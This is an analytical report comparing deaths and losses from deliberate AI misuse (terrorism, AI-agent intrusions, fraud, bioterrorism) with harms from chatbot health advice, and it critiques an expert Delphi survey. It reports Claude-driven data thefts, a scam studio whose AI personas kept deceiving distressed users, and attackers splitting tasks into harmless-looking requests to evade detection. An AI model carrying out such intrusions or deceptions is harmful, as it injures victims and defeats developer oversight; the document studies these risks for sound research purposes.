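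A chatbot may also influence an attacker without giving instructions. Jaswant Singh Chail was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had talked to a chatbot, which he treated as his girlfriend, about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. His case resembles cases of emotional reliance as much as cases of people seeking technical help.

The strongest evidence that an established group uses AI comes from interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria. They said the group had begun using AI years earlier (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). According to ICCT's summary of the research, militants use chatbots to make their explosives more powerful and improve their tactics. Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich writes that its use of AI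 "remains conventional" (quoted in The Decoder, *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*).

Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and their accounts don't give a number of extra deaths. Even so, this evidence may matter more than a list of amateur plots. Boko Haram already has weapons, fighters and experience, so it can put a useful answer into practice. If a group kills 1,000 people a year and chatbots make it 2% more effective, that is 20 extra deaths, which could easily exceed the toll from a dozen mostly unsuccessful plots. (The figures are invented.)

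*Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that AI makes terrorists more efficient without giving them new capabilities. Terrorists tend to prefer cheap, reliable tools. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons but has never demonstrated a serious ability to use them. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) similarly found that four popular chatbots turned already available information into viable attack plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

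The article is probably right about most of the cases on record, but saving attackers time can still lead to deaths. Many would-be attackers lose interest or get caught during weeks of preparation. If a chatbot cuts those weeks to an evening, some of them may carry out attacks they would otherwise have abandoned, even though every fact they used was already online.

### Intrusions into computer systems

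The evidence of completed misuse is much better for cybercrime. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack by AI without substantial human intervention (Smith, 2025, *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case…’*). By September 2026, Anthropic had found similar methods among spies, criminals and political activists. The table lists five of its cases.

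| Who used Claude | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Stole emails from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft gang | Software companies, an airline, an energy company and others | Stole data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company and thousands of customers of another |
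| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organisations | Stole student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations | Got inside at least 14 and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | Took 26 gigabytes from one victim and demanded at least $1.5 million, but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |

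In most of these operations, Claude did much of the work itself. People chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while AI agents searched networks, ran commands and copied data. In one ShinyHunters theft, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. The hackers used stolen passwords, fake login pages and software that the victims hadn't updated. AI made these methods easier to use on many victims at once, so the model probably mattered more for how many break-ins one person could carry out than for whether a break-in was possible.

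The French-speaking activist's campaign is the most plausible example of misuse that a model made possible. Working alone, the activist built software for scanning targets, found a new way into some websites and set up a search engine for stolen personal data, where people could look up supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The ShinyHunters case is less clear because the gang was already known for large thefts. Its affiliates would probably have carried out thefts anyway, though perhaps against fewer companies.

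The amount of stolen data is a poor measure of harm. A database of 300,000 identity records may lead to thousands of frauds or sit unused on a spy agency's server. A much smaller file could reveal where a threatened politician lives. Anthropic similarly separates autonomy from severity, noting that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### Why a cyber test is not a count of attacks

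The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well advanced models carry out simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulations of an entire attack, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute had earlier tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it says GPT-5.5's result suggests that recent gains in cyber skill are not limited to one family of models.

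But completing a simulation is different from attacking a real company. A criminal using the public version of a model would have to get past its safeguards and avoid an account ban. The company's security team might also notice the intrusion and shut it down.

Even a perfectly realistic test would measure only one part of the risk:

successful attacks = attempts × share that get past safeguards × share that breach the target

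The institute's result concerns the last term. If 1,000 criminals a year try to use such a model, 5% get past the safeguards and 40% of those breach their target, there will be 20 successful attacks. If 10,000 people try and the other rates stay the same, there will be 200, and the test result will be identical. (These rates are invented too.)

A model doesn't need to pass the hardest capability tests to do damage. The break-ins in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its more capable Mythos class. Capability tests help predict what attackers may be able to do next, while incident records are better evidence of which attackers exist and what they want.

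### Fraud and other common misuse

The largest official figures on AI-related fraud come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the centre received just over a million complaints in 2025, up from about 860,000 in 2024. The FBI's annual report had a section on AI for the first time. The table combines HSToday's figures with those in PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and an article by AARP, an American organisation for older people. The averages are calculated from the totals.

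| 2025 | All complaints | AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 |
| Reported losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
| Average loss per complaint | About $20,700 | About $39,900 |
| Losses to investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million |

The average loss in AI-related complaints is almost twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which tend to cause large losses, account for 71% of AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses. That difference alone could explain much of the gap, so the gap doesn't show that AI makes a scam twice as profitable.

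The label "AI-related" is also loose. According to PYMNTS, it covers complaints that contained references to AI. These could include an investment scam that promised profits from an AI trading program, even if the scammer never used AI. They would leave out complaints from victims who didn't realise that a language model had written the messages. The FBI says the true number may be higher. It also warns that AI-generated content is becoming harder to detect, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports. The count may therefore be especially likely to leave out the most convincing fakes.

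The real total could be several times larger. If scammers used AI in a third of the cyber-enabled fraud reported to the FBI, which cost $17.7 billion, the AI-related losses would be about $5.9 billion. AARP also notes that many victims never report fraud. But all these figures include any money that scammers would have taken without AI. If they would have taken 80% of the $893 million anyway, AI added about $180 million in losses.

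In one such operation, described in Anthropic's report, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 fake profiles sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people for video calls so that suspicious users could see a human face.

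Claude's contribution is fairly easy to identify here. Scammers ran fake dating profiles long before language models, but they had to pay someone to write each message, whereas Claude could keep thousands of conversations going at once. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and it stayed in character even with some users who mentioned serious illness or acute distress. The harm to those users included false companionship as well as lost money.

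Fraud, like everyday harm, is frequent and spread over many people, so the effect of a countermeasure is much easier to see than it is for terrorism. If a new bank check halved the 22,364 AI-related complaints, the drop would be far too large to be chance, even allowing for scams that hit many people at once. If terrorist plots averaged 12 a year, chance alone would produce eight or fewer in about 15% of years, so a police force with a successful new policy could be unable to prove for years that it worked.

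Sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people, are also a common misuse, but the financial losses the FBI reports are a poor measure of their harm. A victim may lose no money unless someone uses the image for blackmail. The number of images is also a poor measure, because one person may appear in hundreds of them and some victims never learn that an image exists. It would be more useful to survey people about whether this had happened to them and how it had affected their work, relationships and health.

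A campaign can produce a lot of propaganda without reaching many people. One French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with most of them. Counting the articles would make the campaign look like a huge success, though it probably changed very few minds. The operations with the widest reach already had radio or television stations.

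### What the records miss

Some of the cases missing from public records would make models look less dangerous. A would-be attacker who gives up after a refusal or a useless answer usually leaves no public record. If 500 people ask a model for help with a bomb and 490 of them give up because they get no useful help, the police may hear only about the other ten. Researchers would need to know about all 500 to work out how often the model helps.

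Other missing cases would make models look more dangerous if they were counted. Governments may keep foiled plots and foreign weapons programmes secret. Skilled attackers are also less likely than careless ones to appear in the records, because they can divide a project into harmless-looking requests. Anthropic says obvious malicious intent often indicates a lack of sophistication, so a company that searches for obvious intent will mostly find amateurs.

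Open-weight models leave an even larger gap in the records, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computer, where the developer can't read the conversations or ban the user. One Chinese actor in Anthropic's report used Claude to build software for attacking air defences, with targets in Taiwan, while also running another model on an internal network. Anthropic could investigate only the part of the project that involved Claude. If safeguards push more people towards downloadable models, recorded misuse could fall while actual misuse stays the same.

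A company that detects misuse still chooses what to publish. Anthropic says its case studies are notable and novel rather than typical. A longer report next year could mean that misuse had increased, that the company had hired more investigators, or that it had decided to publish more. Because Anthropic publishes so much about Claude, counting published cases could make Claude look more widely misused than models whose developers publish little.

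Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the biology cases. It concludes that the only safe way to provide the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which it can offer itself. That doesn't make the cases misleading, and some are embarrassing for the company because they describe Claude helping people it was supposed to keep out. But Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions and biological agents, so outsiders can't check its judgement about how dangerous the work was.

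Companies could make their records much more useful by publishing the number of accounts they ban for each kind of misuse, using the same definitions every year. They could also give a random sample of those accounts to outside investigators, who could record for each one what the person was trying to do, how far they got, and whether the model gave them anything that a search engine wouldn't have. Investigators would learn more about typical misuse from 400 randomly chosen accounts than from 400 hand-picked ones.

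## Converting both kinds of evidence into expected deaths per year

A deliberate epidemic has never happened, and nobody counts the deaths that follow bad health advice, so comparing the two requires estimates. One published model of biological attacks implies about 12,000 more deaths a year if AI systems reached certain levels of ability. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for health advice. To match those 12,000 deaths, ChatGPT's health advice would have to cause about one more death than it prevents for every 1.2 million person-days of use, counting one person-day for each day a person asks it about health.

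### The GovAI model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the yearly deaths from epidemics that lone attackers start on purpose. A lone attacker here means one to five people acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The estimate multiplies six numbers:

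expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with enough money to buy the equipment, and L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory. O is the share of that group who could also obtain the materials and avoid detection. R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

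Righetti estimates the first four numbers separately for three groups. Where a cell below has two figures, the second applies if AI has crossed the thresholds in Righetti's main scenario.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus (L) | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
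| Could also avoid being stopped (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

For all three groups, E is 20% and D is 2.5 million. (Righetti's own tables label the O figures as the share who "would still be caught", but the calculation uses them as success rates.)

The evidence is much better for some of these numbers than for others. A comes from American statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world, and D comes from the history of natural epidemics. L depends partly on how soon attackers give up. Drawing partly on past bomb plots, Righetti estimates that 32% of attackers who work for a month would still be working at three months, and 8% at a year. An AI system that helped only the most patient attackers would therefore change L very little.

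R is the weakest number because so few people have ever tried anything similar. Past attempts to use biological agents suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates, while plots to kill US presidents suggest about 0.1. Righetti settled on 0.03, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may also miss most people with such intentions. They contain about one American case involving the poison ricin every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it.

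### What would change if AI crossed the thresholds

The main scenario has two conditions. The first is that, in a randomised trial, the latest AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. The increase must be ten percentage points over a control group with the internet and the AI of 2023. The second is that AI helps graduates write attack plans that score an average of 7 out of 9 with judges appointed by the US national security community. Beginners in the Active Site trial did no better on the core tasks with the AI of mid-2025 than without it, so those systems probably did not meet the first condition, though newer ones might.

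If AI met both conditions, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. For these estimates, Righetti assumes that nobody adds safeguards in response.

Most of the increase in the table comes from science graduates. With AI past the thresholds, 20 million × 11% × 26% gives 572,000 of them who could make a virus and avoid being stopped. At 0.06 attempts per million, they would make 0.034 attempts a year. Biology PhDs would add 0.012 and other people 0.010, for a total of about 0.057. One in five attempts would cause an epidemic, so the yearly chance of one would be about 1.1%. The same calculation for today gives only 0.008 attempts a year, three quarters of them by biology PhDs. AI would shift most of the risk from this small group of specialists to the much larger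 group of science graduates.

The higher values of R account for nearly half of the increase. Righetti assumes that people without biology PhDs would try to build a virus twice as often if AI made it easier. If R stayed the same, the yearly chance would rise to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The assumption is reasonable, since people are more likely to attempt something that might work, but a laboratory trial can't test it. One reviewer left R unchanged because raising it seemed too speculative.

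Righetti also considers a scenario in which AI helps someone find a new virus that experts think could spread like COVID-19. The yearly chance rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year because the epidemics would be worse.

### What the reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimates were mostly lower. Across all 11, the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6% and deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000, with a 90% range of 550 to 250,000 around the 8,000. The increase was smaller among the six experts alone, from 5,000 deaths to 7,000.

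The experts' median chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while their median estimate of deaths rose by less than half. These medians don't have to fit together as one person's estimates should, because each was taken separately, and the expert with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other.

The agreement between Righetti and the reviewers is weaker support than it seems. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates, which probably moved their answers closer to Righetti's. They also disagreed so much with one another that their 90% ranges didn't overlap on some of the six numbers. One reviewer doubted that AI could solve the technical problems for a lone attacker at all, while another expected a stronger effect than most people do.

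### Why the medians don't multiply

Multiplying the numbers in the table gives about 28,000 deaths a year with AI past the thresholds and about 4,000 today, roughly double Righetti's totals of 14,000 and 2,000.

The published totals are medians, or middle results, from a simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends much the same procedure for AI risks in general, with experts supplying the ranges.

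However, the 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is a mean. Righetti's range for D runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If D follows a lognormal distribution, in which a result ten times above the median is as likely as one ten times below it, the median is 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million. Using 1 million instead of 2.5 million lowers the product to about 11,000 deaths, which is closer to the published 14,000. The remaining gap probably comes from rounding and from combining three groups, since the groups' medians usually don't add up to the median of their total.

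A mean is larger than a median when a few outcomes are far worse than the rest. Righetti gave the reviewers an example in which an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. Nine times out of ten, the toll is 100,000 or less. But the mean is 1,045,000, and 96% of it comes from the worst outcome. (Righetti gives the mean as 1.4 million, which seems to be a slip.)

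The yearly totals are skewed in the same way. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures how widely the logarithm of the result varies. A 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000 implies a σ of about 1.68, which makes the mean about four times the median. If the totals are roughly lognormal, the mean is about 58,000 deaths a year with AI past the thresholds and about 8,000 today. By this measure, AI would add about 50,000 deaths a year rather than 12,000.

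Righetti describes the 12,000 as additional expected deaths, but it is the difference between two medians, and expected harm is a mean. Someone minimising expected deaths should therefore use a figure closer to 50,000. That figure is much less reliable, because about half of the 58,000 comes from the worst 5% of simulated results, where there is the least evidence. When Righetti leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the average toll per epidemic falls from 1–4.5 million to 0.4–1.1 million, depending on the source. This report uses the 12,000 below because it is the published figure, but it is probably too low as an estimate of expected deaths in this scenario.

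### The matching calculation for health advice

There appears to be no published estimate of how many people die because of chatbot health advice, or of how many survive because of it. An estimate would have to extend the earlier formula for injuries:

net deaths = person-days × clinical share × unsafe share × share acted on × share fatal − deaths prevented

A person-day is one person asking about health on one day. The clinical share is the share of questions about symptoms or managing a condition, rather than insurance or general information. Researchers have measured only the first three terms, and only roughly.

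We can still calculate the break-even point, the rate of net deaths at which health advice would do as much harm as the added biological risk. OpenAI's figure of 40 million people a day gives 14.6 billion person-days a year. Dividing by 12,000 gives a break-even rate of one net death per 1.2 million person-days.

That rate is low partly because most of those days involve little danger. Suppose that a third of the questions are clinical and that a tenth of the answers to those could do severe harm. These inputs are illustrative, not measurements of ChatGPT use. They give about 487 million potentially dangerous answers a year, so the break-even point is one net death per 40,000 of them. If people act on one in ten, it rises to about one net death per 4,000 answers acted on.

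The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of the biological risk. Both ends of Righetti's range include the risk that exists without AI, so they slightly overstate the risk AI would add.

| Estimate of the biological risk | Deaths a year | Person-days per net death | Dangerous answers per net death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Righetti's range | 1,200 | 12.2 million | 406,000 |
| Increase in the experts' median | 2,000 | 7.3 million | 243,000 |
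| Increase in all reviewers' median | 6,000 | 2.4 million | 81,100 |
| Increase in Righetti's median | 12,000 | 1.2 million | 40,600 |
| Rough increase in the mean | 50,000 | 292,000 | 9,730 |
| High end of Righetti's range | 305,000 | 47,900 | 1,600 |

If one in 100,000 dangerous answers led to a net death, health advice would be the larger harm in the first two rows and the smaller harm in the other four. The ranking therefore depends as much on the biological estimate as on any of the health figures.

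### How good are the inputs?

A tenth is close to GPT-5.5's rate of potentially severe errors in NOHARM, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. The rate for the public could be higher or lower, since NOHARM uses doctors' questions to specialists. Untidy questions from patients could raise the rate. Every system did worse when Wu and colleagues changed details of a case that should not have affected the advice.

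The donated chat histories provide a rough check on the illustrative inputs, which imply that 3.3% of answers are dangerous (a tenth of a third). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rated a third or more of clinical conversations as high-risk, but that category includes answers that were only somewhat unsafe. Just 4.4–6.0% of all health conversations got the lowest possible score, so 3.3% is at least the right order of magnitude.

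The clinical share is uncertain too. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, about one in five of which concerned the user's own symptoms or conditions. Using a fifth instead of a third moves the break-even point from one death per 40,000 dangerous answers to one per 24,000. That change is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people act on the answers and how many of them die.

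Chat histories are unlikely to supply those missing rates. Roughly 800 of the 15,555 donated health conversations received the lowest score. At one death per 40,000 such conversations, they would have caused about 0.02 deaths, so even a sample 50 times as large would be expected to include only one death. The sample also excludes anyone killed by ChatGPT's advice, because the researchers recruited living users.

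National death statistics wouldn't settle the question either. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health or wellness each week. If 0.5% of them die each year from any cause, that is 1.15 million deaths. An increase or decrease of 12,000 would change that total by about 1%, which a bad flu season could easily hide.

An average over all dangerous answers also hides the fact that most of the deaths would probably occur in emergencies. Someone having a heart attack may not have time to correct bad advice, as someone with a rash usually does. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergency cases. If one in 1,000 clinical questions described a real emergency, there would be about 4.9 million such questions a year, and at that error rate the chatbot would underestimate the urgency of about 2.5 million.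 If one in every 210 of those cases led to a death from delay, the total would reach 12,000. That rate sounds much more plausible than one in 40,000, though it depends on another invented number and on the assumption that these people would otherwise have gone to hospital in time.

### Deaths that good advice prevents

Subtracting the deaths that chatbots prevent could reverse the result. In the illustrative numbers, about 4.4 billion clinical answers a year are not dangerous. If one in 365,000 of them saved a life, they would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, enough to offset the deaths from dangerous answers if one in 40,000 of those is fatal. The life-saving rate can be that much lower because there are about nine times as many answers that are not dangerous.

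Small changes in these rates can therefore turn a large net harm into a large net benefit. If one dangerous answer in 10,000 leads to a death, the gross toll is about 49,000 deaths a year. If one in a million of the other answers saves a life, they prevent about 4,000 deaths, and the net toll is about 44,000. If one in 50,000 does, they prevent about 88,000 deaths, for a net of about 39,000 lives saved. The published evidence doesn't rule out either case.

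The trials that come closest to measuring the net effect don't suggest a large harm. Bean and colleagues' participants chose about as well with chatbots as without them, and Wu and colleagues' doctors did better with AI, but neither trial measured deaths. Average performance could also stay the same if chatbots saved some people and harmed others, which would still matter to anyone trying to make the answers safer.

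### Testing the comparison

The break-even calculation compares a possible future with something happening now. Righetti's figure of 12,000 deaths a year applies only if AI has crossed both thresholds and nobody has added safeguards. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the best systems have crossed them, and that safeguards stop 80% of the added attacks. The expected increase falls to 1,200 deaths a year (12,000 × 0.5 × 0.2). Health advice would cause as many if it led to one net death per 406,000 dangerous answers. Safeguards would stop fewer attacks if people could download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards.

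Righetti's model also covers only one kind of attack. It leaves out attacks by states and larger terrorist groups, laboratory accidents, and agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. Righetti therefore suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI that crosses the thresholds. The health calculation covers only one company's chatbot and leaves out non-fatal injuries.

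Cyberattacks could also change the comparison, even if no biological attack ever happened. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public access to the most capable models adds about $67.9 billion a year in damage from cyberattacks. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, that is equivalent to about 7,800 deaths a year, which is in the same range as the biological estimate. Most of the estimated damage comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware rather than catastrophic attacks.

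Anterola and colleagues estimate gross harm, which leaves out AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI cancelled 75% of the added damage from common cybercrime, their total would fall to $30.7 billion, or about 3,500 deaths. Comparing their gross figure with a net figure for health advice would therefore make misuse look worse than it is. They also chose many of the inputs themselves for illustration.

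Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number for biological attacks because they think the evidence is too thin to support one. They also point out that multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can underestimate the risk. If an attacker has several ways to complete a step, the chance that at least one works can be much higher than the chance for any single route, so an estimate that considers only one route will be too low.

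Righetti warned the reviewers that people who estimate each step separately may forget that anyone who has completed the early steps is probably unusually skilled and determined, and so more likely to complete the next one. This mistake also makes the final number too low.

Anterola and colleagues are right that nobody should treat 12,000 as a measurement. But people still have to set priorities, and those who do so without giving a number still have some rough figure in mind. With a range from 1,200 to 305,000, we can at least check what a given view assumes. For example, anyone who thinks health advice is clearly the larger problem must expect either a high rate of net deaths from advice or a biological risk near the bottom of the range.

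### The most useful measurement

Measuring the net effect of chatbot advice on deaths among people with urgent symptoms would narrow the comparison most. A laboratory trial of newer AI would also help, because it could show whether the 12,000 figure applies yet. But it wouldn't show how many people would try to start an epidemic or how many would die, so most of the 250-fold range would remain. Nobody knows whether chatbot health advice causes more deaths than it prevents. If it prevents more than it causes, misuse would be the larger source of deaths even at the low end of Righetti's range.

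Researchers could randomly give people with possible emergency symptoms either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine, then check hospital and death records a month later. In the emergency example above, 12,000 net deaths among 4.9 million people is a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point. If 5% of these people would die within a month anyway, a trial would need about 125,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. It would need more if many participants did not have an emergency.

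Like a trial of suicide safeguards, this one would probably need OpenAI's help. An ethics board would probably insist that everyone with obvious signs of a heart attack or stroke be told to call an ambulance. The trial could then test only less obvious emergencies, where people are more likely to need advice and a chatbot is more likely to get it wrong. A smaller trial could measure how long people took to reach hospital.

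## Asking experts to rank the risks

In a large survey from June 2026, experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a severity score of 3.49 out of 5, and false information from AI 3.44. These scores are too crude to establish that misuse and everyday harm are about equally severe, because a single level on the scale covers anything from 100 deaths to a million, and both categories mix very different harms. Probability estimates for specific events are easier to convert into expected deaths, but the main forecasting surveys that collect them cover only biological risk.

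### How a Delphi study works

People usually turn to experts when data don't exist or would come too late. Nobody can count the victims of AI-assisted epidemics before such epidemics happen, and by then it would be too late to prevent them. But OpenAI could run a trial to measure how health advice from its models affects deaths, so a panel's estimate of that effect is only a substitute until the results are in.

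Averaging many guesses helps if people's errors are independent, because overestimates and underestimates then partly cancel. It doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, and specialists who read the same papers probably share quite a few.

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This is a way to avoid two problems with ordinary committees, where junior members may defer to senior ones and people defend positions they have taken in public. Some disagreements disappear once people realise they had understood a question differently. Disagreements that remain after several rounds are more likely to be genuine.

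Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, with 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could add reasons. In October and again in November, they saw the group's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings. 214 experts finished all three rounds.

The study covered the 24 risk subdomains in the AI Risk Repository. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The definitions of these levels cover ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below in shortened form.

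| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
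| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it by the most severe one, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study. An expert who put 60 points on substantial, 35 on severe and 5 on catastrophic would give the risk a score of 3.45 (0.60 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.05 × 5).

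### The ranking

The experts rated every risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues kept that description short to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The table lists the five risks with the highest scores. The figure for false information under pragmatic mitigations comes from the trade publication PPC Land.

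| Risk | Severity score, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% |

Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ more clearly between weapons and false information than their scores do. The estimate for weapons is about 8 percentage points higher, though the margin of error is nearly as large. Mitigation cuts both estimates by a little under half, so the larger absolute fall for weapons (9 points against 6) doesn't show that experts consider misuse easier to prevent. Saeri and colleagues similarly note that risks with higher ratings have more room to fall.

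Neither the false information category nor the weapons and cyberattacks category matches deliberate misuse or everyday harm exactly. By definition, the first covers false information that an AI system spreads inadvertently, but some experts justified their ratings by citing scams and state propaganda, which are misuse. The second ranges from common malware to biological weapons. A biological weapon made with AI could also count under dangerous capabilities, which covers mass harm, intended or not.

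Overreliance and unsafe use matches everyday harm better, since its definition includes emotional dependence and relying on AI in a medical emergency. It ranked 20th by severity but 8th when all 272 experts could pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain the difference, or that experts care about things the scale doesn't capture. The second explanation is plausible because none of the scale's ten kinds of harm covers emotional dependence or lost skill.

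### Why equal scores can hide unequal deaths

The scale treats the step from substantial to severe as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic. In deaths, the steps are enormous and unequal. Suppose a substantial outcome kills 10 people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophic one 2 million. Two invented risks could then have the same score:

| | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Score | Expected deaths |
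|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5 | About 5,000 |
| Risk B | 75% | 0% | 25% | 3.5 | About 500,000 |

Risk B has a hundred times as many expected deaths as Risk A. The real results contain a milder example, in which competitive dynamics and weapons both score 3.49, but competitive dynamics has a 16.6% chance of catastrophe and weapons have a 21.0% chance.

Using only the chance of catastrophe would be an improvement, but the top level has no upper limit. An attack that kills 2 million people and one that kills 200 million both count as catastrophic, as does a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, that loss equals about 11,400 deaths, so the threshold for deaths is nearly 90 times as high as the one for money.

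Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They say that comparing 24 very different risks requires a common scale, and that they adapted theirs from existing frameworks and tested it on six experts. Those experts thought $10 billion was too low a threshold for catastrophe, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion, which left no level for a loss of $50 billion. They say that agreeing on a better scale would require a separate Delphi study.

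That is a fair defence of running the study with an imperfect scale, but it doesn't justify treating a difference of 0.05 points as meaningful or a tie as evidence that two risks would kill similar numbers of people.

### Letting experts rate their own fields

A specialist in cyberattacks probably knows more about them than a specialist in discrimination does. But people often choose a field because they think its problems are serious, and different people rated different risks. If the 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks were more pessimistic by temperament than the 71 on false information, their category would score higher even if the two risks were equally serious.

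Saeri and colleagues accept that the panel may be more worried than other experts, because its members rated their own fields and some of them volunteered. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 20% completed the survey. The researchers chose specialists because they thought general forecasters lacked the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart.

The data are public, so other researchers could check part of this problem by comparing the two ratings from each person who rated both risks. A difference between one person's two ratings can't come from one group being more pessimistic than another. A future survey could also ask some experts to rate a few risks outside their fields.

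Averages hide another kind of disagreement. In an invented example, 28 of the 84 weapons experts put the chance of catastrophe at 60% and the other 56 put it at 1.5%. The mean would be 21%, as in the study, but the median would be 1.5%. Saeri and colleagues report sharp disagreement over how likely catastrophe is, so the 21% is better read as the average of a divided panel than as an estimate the experts share.

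### Is a 10% chance for 18 risks believable?

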